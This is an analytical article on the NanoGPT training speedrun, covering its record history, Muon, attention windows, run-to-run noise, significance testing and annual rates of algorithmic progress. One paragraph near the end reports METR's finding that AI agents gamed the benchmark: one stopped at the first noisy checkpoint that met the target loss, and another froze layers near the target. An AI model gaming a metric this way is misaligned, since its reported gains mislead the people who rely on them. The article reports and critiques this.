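| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention on long sequences | 8.9× |
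| 19 | 13 January 2025 | 3.14 min | 8-bit output layer | 14× |
| 26 | 13 July 2025 | 2.86 min | Batches that start at document boundaries | 16× |
| 41 | 24 October 2025 | 2.35 min | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 19× |
| 69 | by February 2026 | 95.2 s | Better memory access in GPU routines | 28× |
| – | May 2026 | 81.2 s | Small learnable correction in the attention layers | 33× |
| – | June 2026 | 77.3 s | Entry from Recursive_SI | 35× |
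| – | by October 2026 | 39.9 s | Record that Brunborg set out to beat | 68× |
| – | October 2026 | 6.7 s (claimed) | Hints from a table of token sequences, built on CPUs | 403× |

A July note by METR (2026) on the cost of improving the record covers records up to number 82. It gives a time of 85.56 seconds for record 78, from March 2026.

Records came in bursts. Between early October and late November 2024, eleven records cut the time from 31.4 to 4.66 minutes. Nobody set a record from late January to late May 2025. Another eleven followed in September 2025, but they only lowered the time from 2.81 to 2.45 minutes. The first 20 records made training 15 times as fast in less than eight months, while the next 57 roughly doubled the speed again over fourteen months.

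The last two rows break this pattern. The record time nearly halved between June and October 2026, and Brunborg's entry would be six times as fast as the one before it. In Jordan's list, the largest speedup from a single record is a factor of 1.47.

### How entrants trade loss for time

An entrant gains nothing by finishing with a loss well below the 3.28 target. If a change lowers the final loss, the entrant can drop training steps until the loss is back near the target. A change that only speeds up each step shortens the run directly.

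The Yale students' record is an example of this exchange. They ran most of their tests on eight H200s, a successor to the H100 with faster memory. On these, the existing record code took 80.40 seconds over 1,440 scheduled steps and reached a loss of 3.2794. Dropping 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss at 3.2832, which is too high. With their new component and 1,410 steps, the model reached 3.2787 in 79.85 seconds. The component therefore used up about 1.1 of the 1.64 seconds that the shorter schedule saved.

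The component corrects the output of an attention layer, which gathers information from the tokens read so far. For each token, the layer computes a weighted mix of those tokens' vectors, including its own. The token's own information also bypasses the layer, so including it in the mix is partly redundant. The students first removed the redundant part completely in three late layers, and every run ended with a loss just above the target. They then let the model learn how much to remove in each head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. This added only 36 parameters across six layers and lowered the loss enough for the students to drop the 30 steps.

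Most of their other ideas failed, even some that saved a lot of time. Halving the width of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, made the run about 13 seconds faster but raised the loss by 0.04. Thirty steps lowered the loss by about 0.004, so on a rough linear estimate the narrower model would need another 320 steps to catch up, which would take about 15 seconds even at its faster pace. Several newer optimizers failed because they rely on averages over long stretches of training. *modded nanoGPT WR* reports that these averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, which is longer than the whole run.

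### Muon

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices. A layer multiplies the vector that describes a token by a weight matrix to get a new vector. To improve the weight matrix, an optimizer combines gradients from recent steps into an update matrix $G$ and subtracts a small multiple of $G$ from the weights.

Any matrix can be written as

$$G = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions. The diagonal entries of $S$, called singular values, give the update's strength in each direction. A few singular values are often much larger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly changes how the layer responds in those few directions, and the layer learns slowly in the others.

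Muon orthogonalises the update by replacing $G$ with approximately $UV^\top$. This keeps the directions and sets all the singular values to about 1, so the update is about equally strong in every direction.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides $G$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which guarantees that no singular value exceeds 1. Starting from the result, $X$, it then repeats the following calculation five times:

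$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

The calculation leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and turns each singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$, where $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$.

Suppose the update has singular values of 0.5 and 0.01, so that it is 50 times as strong in the first direction as in the second. Over the five rounds, the smaller value goes from 0.01 to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70. The larger one ends at 0.77, so the update is now about 1.1 times as strong in the first direction as in the second.

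The values end up between about 0.68 and 1.13 rather than at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this made no difference to the trained model. Accepting the inaccuracy let him choose a large $a$, which more than triples a small singular value in each round, so five rounds are enough. The iteration also works with 16-bit numbers, which GPUs multiply quickly. Muon also needs less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

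Jordan credits Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse with the idea of using Newton–Schulz iteration here. They had suggested it for the calculations in Shampoo, the optimizer family behind AlgoPerf's first winner. Jordan worked out many of the details by experiment during another speedrun, which aimed to train CIFAR-10 models faster.

Muon cut the NanoGPT record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and improvements to it brought the time down to 22.3 minutes a week later. In record 6, Jordan divided the orthogonalisation work among the eight GPUs, cutting the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. This 14 percent saving suggests that Muon's overhead had been well above the 2 percent Jordan gives as its upper limit, and that staying under that limit depends on dividing the work. Later refinements saved much less time. In September 2025, an entrant replaced Newton–Schulz iteration with Polar Express and saved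 about 0.4 seconds.

### FlexAttention and short attention windows

Until November 2024, the record code cut the training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each token could attend to all the earlier tokens in its sequence, about 512 on average.

In record 12, an entrant replaced these short pieces with sequences of about 65,000 tokens. If every token had attended to all earlier ones, each attention layer would have compared about 2.1 billion pairs of tokens. FlexAttention, a tool that PyTorch's developers had just released, can avoid most of these comparisons. The programmer writes a rule for which pairs count, such as pairs from the same document that are at most 1,024 tokens apart, and the compiler produces a routine that skips blocks of pairs the rule excludes entirely. With a window of 1,024 tokens, at most 67 million pairs would remain, about 1/32 of the total.

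A sliding window gives most tokens more context than the old scheme did, because a token no longer loses its context by falling near the start of a piece. More context makes the next token easier to predict, so the model can reach the target in fewer steps. The record fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes.

Entrants then varied the attention window. In record 13 it started short and lengthened during training, which brought the time down to 4.66 minutes. A model learns the relations between neighbouring words first, so long windows early in the run would mostly waste time. Record 20 used long windows in some layers and short ones in others, as Google's Gemma 2 models do. By September 2025 entrants had moved from FlexAttention to Flash Attention 3, a library of attention routines written for H100-type chips. This switch, a limit of 2,048 tokens per document and a new window schedule together saved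 almost 5 seconds.

### An 8-bit output layer

The model's last layer, often called the head, turns the description of each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, each description is a list of 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the head is a matrix with about 39 million entries. Multiplying by this matrix accounts for nearly a third of the starting model's multiplications by weights.

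An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but rounding errors are larger because an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values. To reduce these errors, the program scales the numbers by constants into the range that the 8-bit format represents best. It then converts them to 8 bits, multiplies them, and reverses the scaling in the result, which it stores more precisely. The head is a good place to start using 8-bit multiplication because it is the last layer, so its rounding errors don't pass through further layers.

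If the run consisted only of multiplications by weights, halving the time for a third of them would save about 15 percent. Record 19 introduced the 8-bit head and took 7.6 percent less time than record 18, but part of that saving came from two other changes, an offset to the output scores and a higher final learning rate. The scaling constants also need care. Jordan adjusted them in May 2025, expecting a small improvement, and now thinks the change probably raised the loss slightly.

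### Document alignment and batch sizes

The training text is one long stream of web documents with a marker between documents. At every step, the program takes a slice of this stream for each GPU. In earlier records, a slice began where the previous one had ended, usually in the middle of a document. The model then had to predict the rest of that document without the opening as context, which made prediction harder for reasons unrelated to how well it models the language.

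Since record 26, slices start at the beginning of a document. This comes close to breaking the rule against changing the data, but the rules let entrants decide how to divide the stream into sequences, and Jordan accepted the entry. The time fell from 2.896 to 2.863 minutes, or 2 seconds. The entrant had also lengthened the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls, so alignment may not account for the whole saving. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the saving from alignment at roughly 3 seconds, including a later refinement.

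Entrants have also changed the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. Small batches give noisier gradients, but early in training a rough estimate of the best direction is enough, so frequent updates from small batches work well. Later, the model benefits from the more accurate gradients of larger batches. The code for record 46 therefore increases the batch size in three stages.

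The best batch size also differs between parts of the model. In record 39, the program updates the embeddings and the output layer only every second step, using the gradients from both steps, which doubles their effective batch size. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that using different batch sizes saves 4 seconds. The record fell by only 1.7 seconds, so even people who know the code well can tell only roughly how much time a single change saves.

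### Where the speedup came from

In April 2026 METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their main ideas came from. Imported ideas, such as Flash Attention 3, came directly from a paper or a software library. Adapted ideas needed substantial changes first. One example is a pattern of connections between layers that came from the U-net, an image-processing network. Invented ideas, such as Muon, originated in the speedrun. METR found that imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times.

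These factors multiply because each record starts from the time of the one before:

$$\frac{T_1}{T_{77}} = \frac{T_1}{T_2} \times \frac{T_2}{T_3} \times \cdots \times \frac{T_{76}}{T_{77}}$$

Grouping the fractions on the right by type of idea gives a factor of 6.7 for imported ideas, 3.0 for adapted ideas and 1.6 for invented ideas. Their product is about 32, and rounding can explain the difference from the total of 31. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for 55 percent of the speedup, adapted ideas for 32 percent and invented ideas for about 14 percent.

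Counting seconds saved would exaggerate the early improvements relative to later ones, because the early runs were much longer. A 1% speedup would save 27 seconds on Karpathy's run but less than a second on the March 2026 record. Muon alone saved 6.5 minutes, which is longer than any run after record 11.

According to METR, Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Muon's record sped up training by a factor of 1.26, which leaves a factor of about 1.27 for all the other inventions combined. That is a small gain from roughly 19 records, though by then entrants were working on code that many others had already improved.

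A large share of the ideas in the speedrun came from existing research. Karpathy's baseline followed a 2019 design, and in the first months entrants updated it with already published methods, such as rotary position encoding. The speed of early improvement therefore reflects several years of earlier research as well as new progress in 2024.

METR also rated each record by how hard its idea would have been to find. Shallow changes include tuning a setting or upgrading a library. Moderate changes require expertise to adapt a known method. Deep changes are new or draw on a distant field, and breakthroughs are original research that others adopt widely. METR counts Muon as a breakthrough because developers of much larger models have adopted it. Of the total 31-fold speedup, shallow and moderate changes together contributed a factor of about 21, and deep changes and breakthroughs contributed the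 remaining factor of about 1.5 (31/21). On a logarithmic scale, shallow and moderate changes account for 89 percent of the speedup.

That result depends on some debatable ratings. METR's example of a relatively shallow change with a large effect is the switch to FlexAttention in record 12. The entrant mostly had to adopt a new tool, and PyTorch's developers had already done the difficult work. But the entrant also had to see that the tool made much longer sequences practical. If record 12 counted as deep, the factor for shallow and moderate changes would fall from 21 to about 15, and the factor for deeper ideas would rise from 1.5 to 2.1.

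In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach sorts the gains up to the end of 2025 by the part of the training process that entrants changed, and finds that architecture contributed most. He uses "architecture" broadly to mean algorithmic improvements other than to the optimizer, including new activation functions and connections between layers, rather than a switch to a fundamentally different kind of model. He could not divide up the medium track's gains the same way, because most of them arrived at once when Jordan scaled up the small-track code.

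The early records support Gundlach's finding. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce speedrun improvements, gives each of them a category. Multiplying the speedups within each category for records 2 to 10 gives these totals:

| Category | Records | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 5, 8, 9 | 2.15× |
| Embeddings | 2 | 1.43× |
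| Optimizer | 3, 4 | 1.41× |
| Parallelisation, framework and number format | 6, 7, 10 | 1.33× |
| All | 2–10 | 5.77× |

Architecture's lead would be larger if the category included record 2's rotary position encoding, which changes the model, though that record also involved a better learning rate. METR found that attention and parallelisation became more important in the middle of the contest, followed by optimizers and GPU routines in the later records.

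METR's author used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to help classify the records, and Gundlach used Claude to attribute the gains. Both classifications therefore rely on a language model's judgement, and they may share errors because the two tools come from the same family of models. Many records also combine several changes, which would be a problem even for a more careful reader. Record 5 produced the largest single gain in Jordan's list, and the benchmark files it under architecture. One of its four changes was to pad the embedding table with unused rows, which makes the matrix a more convenient size for the GPU but does not help the model learn. The record time alone does not show how much of the 1.47-fold gain came from the padding. Finding out would require retraining the model with each of the four changes removed in turn.

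## How reliable a single record is

The Yale students' record of May 2026 beat the previous one by 0.6 seconds, less than 1 percent. The same code's run time can vary by more than that from one server to another, so a slightly faster run does not by itself show that the code has improved.

### Where the variation comes from

A training run starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the training data in a random order. Programmers can make both repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random numbers.

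Two runs with the same seed can still give different results, because computers round numbers and the rounding error depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and the tiny differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

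Mattson and colleagues name two further causes. Some software times several routines for the same operation and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs. Some large systems update the model without waiting for every chip, so the order in which gradients arrive varies. In MLPerf's Go task, the amount of training needed varied considerably even between runs with the same seed.

All of these causes change how well the model learns. Differences between nominally identical machines also change how long each step takes.

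### Reruns of DAWNBench and MLPerf entries

Coleman and colleagues reran the top DAWNBench entries with unchanged settings, usually five times each, and collected the repeated runs that MLPerf entrants had submitted. They report the spread in time-to-target as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. They define it as the variance divided by the mean, apparently by mistake, since that ratio would be in seconds and not a percentage. The table gives some of their results.

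| Entry | Contest | Coefficient of variation | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1 GPU server, fast.ai | DAWNBench | 5.3% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, 4 GPU servers, fast.ai | DAWNBench | 11.2% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, 8 GPU servers, fast.ai | DAWNBench | 9.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, 16 GPU servers, fast.ai | DAWNBench | 12.2% | 100% |
| AmoebaNet-D, 1 TPU | DAWNBench | 2.3% | 100% |
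| GNMT, 1 GPU server | MLPerf | 0.2% | 100% |
| ResNet, 1 GPU server | MLPerf | 6.7% | 100% |
| Transformer, 1 GPU server | MLPerf | 13.8% | 100% |

Coleman and colleagues call the metric largely stable. It is stable enough for their purpose, because a spread of 12 percent doesn't hide a twofold difference in speed, but it can hide a lead of 5 percent. The fast.ai entries used progressive resizing, which seems to make learning less predictable. The DAWNBench entries without such methods varied by at most 4.5 percent. Some larger Transformer entries, which the published table omits, varied by more than 14 percent.

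Most of the variation in training time comes from the number of passes through the data. MLPerf's 24-server Transformer entry needed 7.2 passes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and each pass took 56.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A typical deviation in the number of passes therefore changes the total time by about two minutes, while a typical deviation in the time per pass changes it by about 3 seconds. Across the five large entries that Coleman and colleagues examined, the time per pass varied by less than 3 percent.

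Systems improvements are much easier to establish than algorithmic ones. An engineer who speeds up a routine can measure the gain in a few minutes of steady running, but someone who claims that a model learns faster has to show it over repeated full runs.

### Runs that miss the target

Two of the fast.ai entries sometimes finished without reaching 93 percent accuracy. A user who needs a model of that quality then has to start again. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average to get one success, and all but the last of them fail. With $T_s$ for the length of a successful run and $T_f$ for the length of a failed one, the expected time is

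$$E = T_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,T_f$$

If successful and failed runs take equally long, a success rate of 80 percent multiplies the expected time to reach the target by 1.25, and a rate of 60 percent by 1.67. At 60 percent, a four-server entry that takes 10 minutes per attempt would need 16.7 minutes on average, so a rival that always succeeds in 13 minutes would be the better choice despite its slower record. The actual increase may be larger, because a successful run can stop as soon as it reaches the target, while a failed one continues to the end of its schedule.

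Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If three of the five succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 15 to 95 percent, which puts the multiplier between 1.06 and 6.8. Even if all five succeed, the interval extends down to 48 percent.

### How the contests deal with noise

In MLPerf's first two rounds, entrants had to submit five runs for each vision task and ten for every other task. The organisers dropped the fastest and slowest and averaged the rest, so one lucky or unlucky run had little effect on the result. If five runs take 100, 101, 102, 103 and 140 minutes, the plain average is 109.2 and MLPerf's is 102.

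Mattson and colleagues studied the reference code and chose these numbers so that 90 percent of the results from one system would lie within 5 percent for vision tasks and within 10 percent for the others. The average speedup of 1.3 between the two rounds is well outside that range, but a lead of 3 percent over a rival could easily be chance. Lower quality targets would have made the benchmark cheaper to run, but they set the targets late in training, partly because accuracy fluctuates most at the beginning. In five runs of the image classifier, the first 30 passes were considerably noisier than the later ones.

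MLPerf's clock runs until the model reaches the target, so a slow learner shows up as a longer time. NanoGPT entrants normally choose the number of steps in advance. Their runs all take about the same time, and the randomness shows up in the final loss. That is why Jordan's rules, in their October 2025 wording, test the mean loss at a significance level of 0.01. If $n$ runs have a mean loss of $\bar{L}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the usual test calculates

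$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{L}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten runs, $t$ has to exceed 2.82. An entry whose true mean is exactly 3.28 would pass only one time in a hundred, so entrants have to aim slightly lower. If the standard deviation is 0.0013, ten runs must average 3.2788 or less, while forty need only average 3.2795.

Reaching that margin takes extra training time. In the tests in *modded nanoGPT WR*, dropping 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.0038, so a loss difference of 0.001 corresponds to about 0.43 seconds, or half a percent of the run. At this rate, if two entrants have equally good code, one who does forty runs can claim a time about 0.3 seconds shorter than one who stops at ten. That difference is half the gain of the Yale students' record.

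In 2025, records 22 to 25 all fell under the exemption for entries that only make the code faster. The holder of record 24 tested the loss anyway. Records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281, which is 0.001 above the target. If the exchange rate between loss and time was similar in 2025, that excess was worth about 0.9 seconds, which is more than either record 23 or record 24 had saved.

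Jordan let all four records stand. He blames their mean loss above 3.28 on his own earlier change to the 8-bit output layer. If he is right, the four gains are real, because each entrant started from code with the same flaw, but the times are all about half a percent too low. Record 26 brought the mean loss back below 3.28, so its listed gain of 1.1 percent is probably too small.

The entry guide of a related contest on eight H100s, *record submissions*, also sets a minimum margin: entrants must improve the loss by at least 0.005 and show this at the same significance level, though systems-only entries are again exempt. At the rate above, a loss difference of 0.005 corresponds to about 2.7 percent of the NanoGPT run time. Only two of the twenty records from 22 to 41 cut the time by more than that, so such a margin would keep out many real records as well as many false ones.

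### Timing a record on a different machine

The significance test covers only the loss. To compare times, the NanoGPT community reruns the old code. In its July 2026 note, METR describes a record set when the official time to beat was 86.10 seconds. On the entrant's machine, the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The maintainer checked the difference of 0.52 seconds and subtracted it from the official time, which gave a new record of 85.58 seconds.

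The new code never ran in 85.58 seconds on that machine. Its measured time was slower than the old record, so comparing the two directly would have meant rejecting a real improvement. Subtracting the difference corrects for a slow server, as long as the entrant times both versions on the same server.

The official time is now a sum of many measured differences, each with its own error. Entrants are more likely to submit a change when the error favours it, so the errors don't cancel out. If fifty records each overstated their gain by 0.1 percent of the run time, the official time would be about 5 percent too low. The gap between 86.10 and 86.74 seconds could come from these accumulated errors or from a slower machine. Rerunning the first and latest code side by side would distinguish the two explanations, because it measures the whole speedup at once.

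### How many runs a gain of half a percent needs

Five of the twenty records from number 22 to number 41 cut the time by less than 0.5 percent. Suppose an old version averages 80 seconds and a new one 79.6, a gain of 0.5 percent, and single runs of each have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of $0.4 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.57$ seconds, so the new version would look slower in about one comparison out of four.

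Averaging $n$ runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to $0.4 \times \sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at a significance level of 0.01, the true difference has to be 3.17 times as large as this standard deviation:

$$n = 2 \times \left(3.17 \times \frac{0.4}{0.4}\right)^2 \approx 20.1$$

So the entrant needs 21 runs of each version, which take about 56 minutes in total. In the fraction, the noise is on top and the gain below, so the number of runs grows with the square of the noise:

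| Standard deviation of a single run | Runs of each version to detect a 0.5% gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21 |
| 1% | 81 |
| 5% | about 2,000 |
| 12.2% | about 12,000 |

The last row has the noise of fast.ai's 16-server entry. Nobody could have established a half-percent gain in DAWNBench by timing whole runs. This is possible in the NanoGPT speedrun only because its runs are short and vary little.

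### Keeping the best of many attempts

An entrant who tries 100 changes that do nothing, and times each of them once, will find some that look faster. If run times have a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the best of the 100 will on average appear to save 1.25 percent. Testing every change at a significance level of 0.01 doesn't solve the problem, because the chance that at least one useless change passes is 63 percent.

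A list of records is selected in a similar way, since it includes only results that beat all earlier ones. If 100 entrants submitted equally good code and the organisers accepted single runs, the list would contain about five records on average, counting the first. The list would look like steady progress followed by a slowdown, because each lucky result is harder to beat than the last.

Measuring the best candidate again with fresh runs after choosing it gives an unbiased average, because the new runs did not influence the choice. When METR did this with improvements found by AI agents, the apparent gains of two older models disappeared. The maintainer's check of a new speedrun entry can serve the same purpose.

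When entrants compare absolute times, this kind of luck has a limited effect. Even the best of 10,000 useless attempts would appear only about 1.9 percent faster, which is negligible next to a total speedup of more than 30 times. But luck can still account for the entire gain in a small record, and it can add up across a list built from differences between times.

### Tuning to the target

NanoGPT entrants also test every idea on the same 10,485,760 validation tokens. A change may lower the loss because it happens to suit those documents. Repeating the training run would not reveal this, since the validation text stays the same.

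This effect is small because the validation set is large. Suppose two versions of the model typically differ by 0.3 in their loss on a single token. If the tokens were independent, the chance difference in the average would be $0.3/\sqrt{10{,}485{,}760}$, or about 0.0001. Picking the best of 100 equally good versions would then lower the measured loss by about 0.00025. Even if each of 80 records contained that much false progress, the total would be 0.02, equivalent to roughly 10 percent of the run time. Tokens from one document are not independent, so the real effect could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to matter much for the overall speedup.

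A separate problem is that entrants fit their methods to the target loss of 3.28. They lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes the loss drop, and time the schedule so that the loss reaches the target just as the run finishes. The record therefore measures progress at a single loss value. One method might reach 3.28 in 80 seconds and 3.20 in 130, while another takes 85 and 120. The speedrun would rank the first method higher, although the second would be better for training a model to 3.20.

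METR's note describes two extreme examples, both by AI agents. One agent kept training past the end of the schedule and stopped at the first check that met the target, which saved 0.55 percent. This also exploits noise, because a fluctuating loss can reach 3.28 before its average does. Another agent stopped updating the feed-forward layers once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved 0.5 percent. The speedrun's maintainer said he would reject both changes as brittle.

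In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach writes that the speedrun "suffers from benchmark hacking". On his project page, Jordan responds to the objection that the contest is just overfitting to the validation loss, but he mainly discusses whether the methods work for larger models.

Coleman and colleagues tested DAWNBench's speed-tuned models for overfitting. They collected 2,864 photographs from Flickr, all posted after the start of 2014 so that none could be in ImageNet, and had people check the labels. They then retrained the models and compared them with a standard, downloadable ResNet-50 on these photographs.

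| Model | Top-5 accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 89.5% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.2% |
| Standard ResNet-152 | 93.2% |
| Speed-tuned ResNet-50, 1 TPU | 92.6% |
| Speed-tuned ResNet-50, fast.ai, 1 to 16 servers | 91.3–91.9% |
| Speed-tuned AmoebaNet-D, 1 TPU | 91.3% |

The largest shortfall against the standard ResNet-50 is 0.9 percentage points, or about 26 images. At this sample size, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about one point, so the shortfall may be chance. But all four fast.ai versions did slightly worse than the standard model, so a small real loss is possible. On translation, the speed-tuned MLPerf models trained more than 50 times as fast as the reference versions and scored about as well on a newer set of sentences.

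These results are good evidence that DAWNBench entrants did not gain their speed by fitting the ImageNet validation set. But the comparison can't detect overfitting that the entrants' models share with the standard model, which appeared after researchers had been using that validation set for years. The new photographs also cover only 886 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the collectors took them from the most relevant search results, which may make them easier to classify than average.

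The test also can't detect tuning to the target, because a model can reach 93 percent quickly, do equally well on new pictures, and still have no advantage at 94 percent. The result doesn't carry over to the NanoGPT speedrun, where entrants have done some 80 rounds of selection on one validation set. A similar check there would take little compute. Someone could train the baseline and a recent record and compare their losses on FineWeb documents that are in neither the training data nor the validation set.

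## From record times to an annual rate

Run-to-run noise can account for a half-percent improvement in the record, but it barely affects a 31-fold speedup. The annual rate is much less certain than the speedup itself, because it depends on how many years of progress the speedup is taken to represent. Depending on that choice, the same record history gives 6.6×, 2× or 1.6× a year.

### Three calculations

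The simplest calculation uses the contest's own dates. METR counts from the 45-minute baseline of late May 2024 to the 1.43-minute record of March 2026. That is 22 months, or 1.83 years, so the annual factor and the halving time are

$$g = \left(\frac{45}{1.43}\right)^{1/1.83} \approx 6.6 \qquad\qquad h = \frac{1.83 \times \ln 2}{\ln (45/1.43)} \approx 0.37 \text{ years}$$

On average, the record time halved every 4.4 months.

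One can also count only from record 19, in January 2025, after which progress became much slower. METR reports that entrants cut the training time by another 57 percent between then and April 2026, and that no single record in this period contributed more than 8 percent. A cut of 57 percent leaves 43 percent of the time, which is a speedup of $1/0.43 = 2.33$ in 15 months:

$$g = 2.33^{1/1.25} \approx 2.0$$

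At this pace, the record time halves about once a year. Jordan's stricter timing rules and a newer version of PyTorch made the listed times about 3 percent longer during this period, but correcting for that only changes the rate from 1.96 to 2.01.

Gundlach treats the baseline as a stand-in for the way OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. He therefore spreads a gain of about 30× over the seven years from 2019 to 2026:

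$$g = 30^{1/7} \approx 1.6$$

That corresponds to a halving time of about 17 months. His exact figure is 1.61× a year, for operations rather than training time.

The annual rates of 6.6× and 1.6× come from almost the same total speedup. They differ because one calculation divides the logarithm of the speedup by 1.83 years and the other by 7 years.

### Sensitivity to the first and last dates

The table shows how the annual factor changes with the starting record. The last two columns extend the period to early October 2026, one ending with the 39.9-second record that Brunborg set out to beat and the other with the 6.7 seconds he claims for his own entry.

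| Counting from | To 1.43 min, March 2026 | To 39.9 s, October 2026 | To 6.7 s (claimed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1, May 2024 | 6.6× | 6.0× | 13× |
| Record 2, June 2024 | 5.5× | 5.2× | 11× |
| Record 3, October 2024 | 6.9× | 6.1× | 15× |
| Record 12, November 2024 | 2.5× | 2.9× | 7.6× |
| Record 19, January 2025 | 1.9× | 2.5× | 6.9× |
| Record 26, July 2025 | 2.7× | 3.3× | 14× |

Leaving out only the baseline lowers the annual rate through March 2026 from 6.6× to 5.5×, because it removes the 30 percent cut in time that Jordan made in the nine days after Karpathy's run. Starting at record 3 raises the rate again, because the period then excludes the summer of 2024, when nobody set a record.

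Starting from record 19 gives the lowest rate in each column. That record came at the end of the steepest fall and just before several months of very little progress, so anyone who starts counting at the bend in the curve will get a low figure. Starting six months later gives 2.7× a year instead of 1.9×.

Brunborg's entry alone would roughly double or triple the rates in the middle column, and more than triple the one with the latest start. The seven-year rate is less sensitive, rising to 1.8× with the 39.9-second record and to 2.4× with the claimed one.

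Differences between machines can distort an annual rate calculated over a short period. *modded nanoGPT WR* reports that recent record code took 85.9 seconds on H100s rented from another provider, about 4 seconds longer than the official time for nearly the same code. A 5 percent timing error changes an annual rate by less than 3 percent when the rate is calculated over 22 months, but by 34 percent when it is calculated over two. The official record fell by about 5 percent between March and May 2026, so comparing times from different machines could have hidden the whole improvement or made it look twice as large.

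### What year the baseline represents

The date of a record shows when an entrant made an idea work in this code, which may be years after the idea was discovered. Researchers published rotary position encoding in 2021, and Jordan added it to the speedrun in June 2024. Record 5 used an activation function and an attention normalisation that were also published by 2021, three years before the record. Nearly all of the first 20 records used existing ideas, so the contest's dates compress several years of research into less than eight months.

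The medium track is an even clearer example. Its first record after the baseline was a 12-fold speedup, because Jordan scaled up code that entrants had spent months improving on the small track. That figure overstates how much training methods improved between the two entries.

Dividing by seven years removes this distortion if Karpathy's run is about as efficient as training was in 2019. Jordan's project page supports the assumption. It says the baseline produces a model on par with the smallest GPT-2, and a comment in its source text describes the run as closer to a replication of GPT-2 than to optimised training. Karpathy also kept the 2019 architecture. But his run had several advantages that OpenAI lacked in 2019, and they affect the seven-year rate in different ways.

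| In Karpathy's run but not in OpenAI's | Effect on a rate counted from 2019 |
|---|---|
| Training text from FineWeb instead of OpenAI's own collection of web pages | Too low if better data counts as progress; none if the question is about methods with the data held fixed |
| One pass over the text instead of many | Too low, because this saving came before the contest started |
| FlashAttention and fused GPU routines | Too low for training time; little effect on a count of operations |
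| 16-bit arithmetic on GPUs | Too low for training time; no effect on a count of operations |
| H100 chips | None, because the baseline and the later records both ran on H100s |

Gundlach estimates that the two advantages in data together account for roughly a 10× gain for the smallest GPT-2, which would raise the total gain to about 300× and the annual rate to about 2.2×. He considers the 10× estimate rough, partly because OpenAI published little about the original training. He assumes that OpenAI made ten passes through its training text, but thinks the true number could be three times higher or lower.

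The measured gain from faster GPU code depends on which chip is used to run the 2019 code. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers have to work hard just to keep utilisation from falling as chips get faster. If so, the 2019 code would run at a lower share of peak speed on an H100 than it did on the chips of its time. Comparing the old and new code on an H100 would then show a large gain from engineering, even if utilisation had stayed level from one generation of chips to the next. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707× gain since 2019 on fixed hardware, or 2.6× a year, which includes FlashAttention and 16-bit arithmetic.

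The 16-bit format may account for little of this. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying OpenAI trained GPT-2 on TPU v3 chips, which already multiplied 16-bit numbers. Karpathy also says the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5× a year, but cheaper hardware contributed to the drop.

The rate is also biased upward, because some of the gains counted as progress since 2019 were already possible then. Jordan quotes Karpathy as saying that his code still had "a lot of pending optimizations". For example, someone in 2019 could have tuned the learning rate better, so a gain from better tuning in 2024 may not come from anything researchers learned in between.

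This bias is probably modest. If everything Jordan gained in record 2 had been available in 2019, the remaining speedup would be 22×, and the annual rate over the seven years would fall from 1.64× to 1.56×. Even if half of the total speedup had been available then, the remaining factor of about 16 would give a rate of 1.48×. The omitted data improvements could raise the rate by more than that, so 1.6× is more likely too low than too high as a measure of all software progress at this model size. These objections are weaker if the figure is used to measure progress in architectures and optimizers alone.

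Splitting the seven years at record 19 gives two rates. The speedup by then was 14.3×, or 1.56× a year over the six years from 2019 to 2025. After that, the rate was about 2× a year. The difference doesn't show that research in general got faster, because later entrants were trying to reach this particular loss on this hardware, which nobody was doing before 2024. Also, a third of the later records were inventions, so up to two-thirds may still have drawn on older research.

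### The slowdown of early 2025

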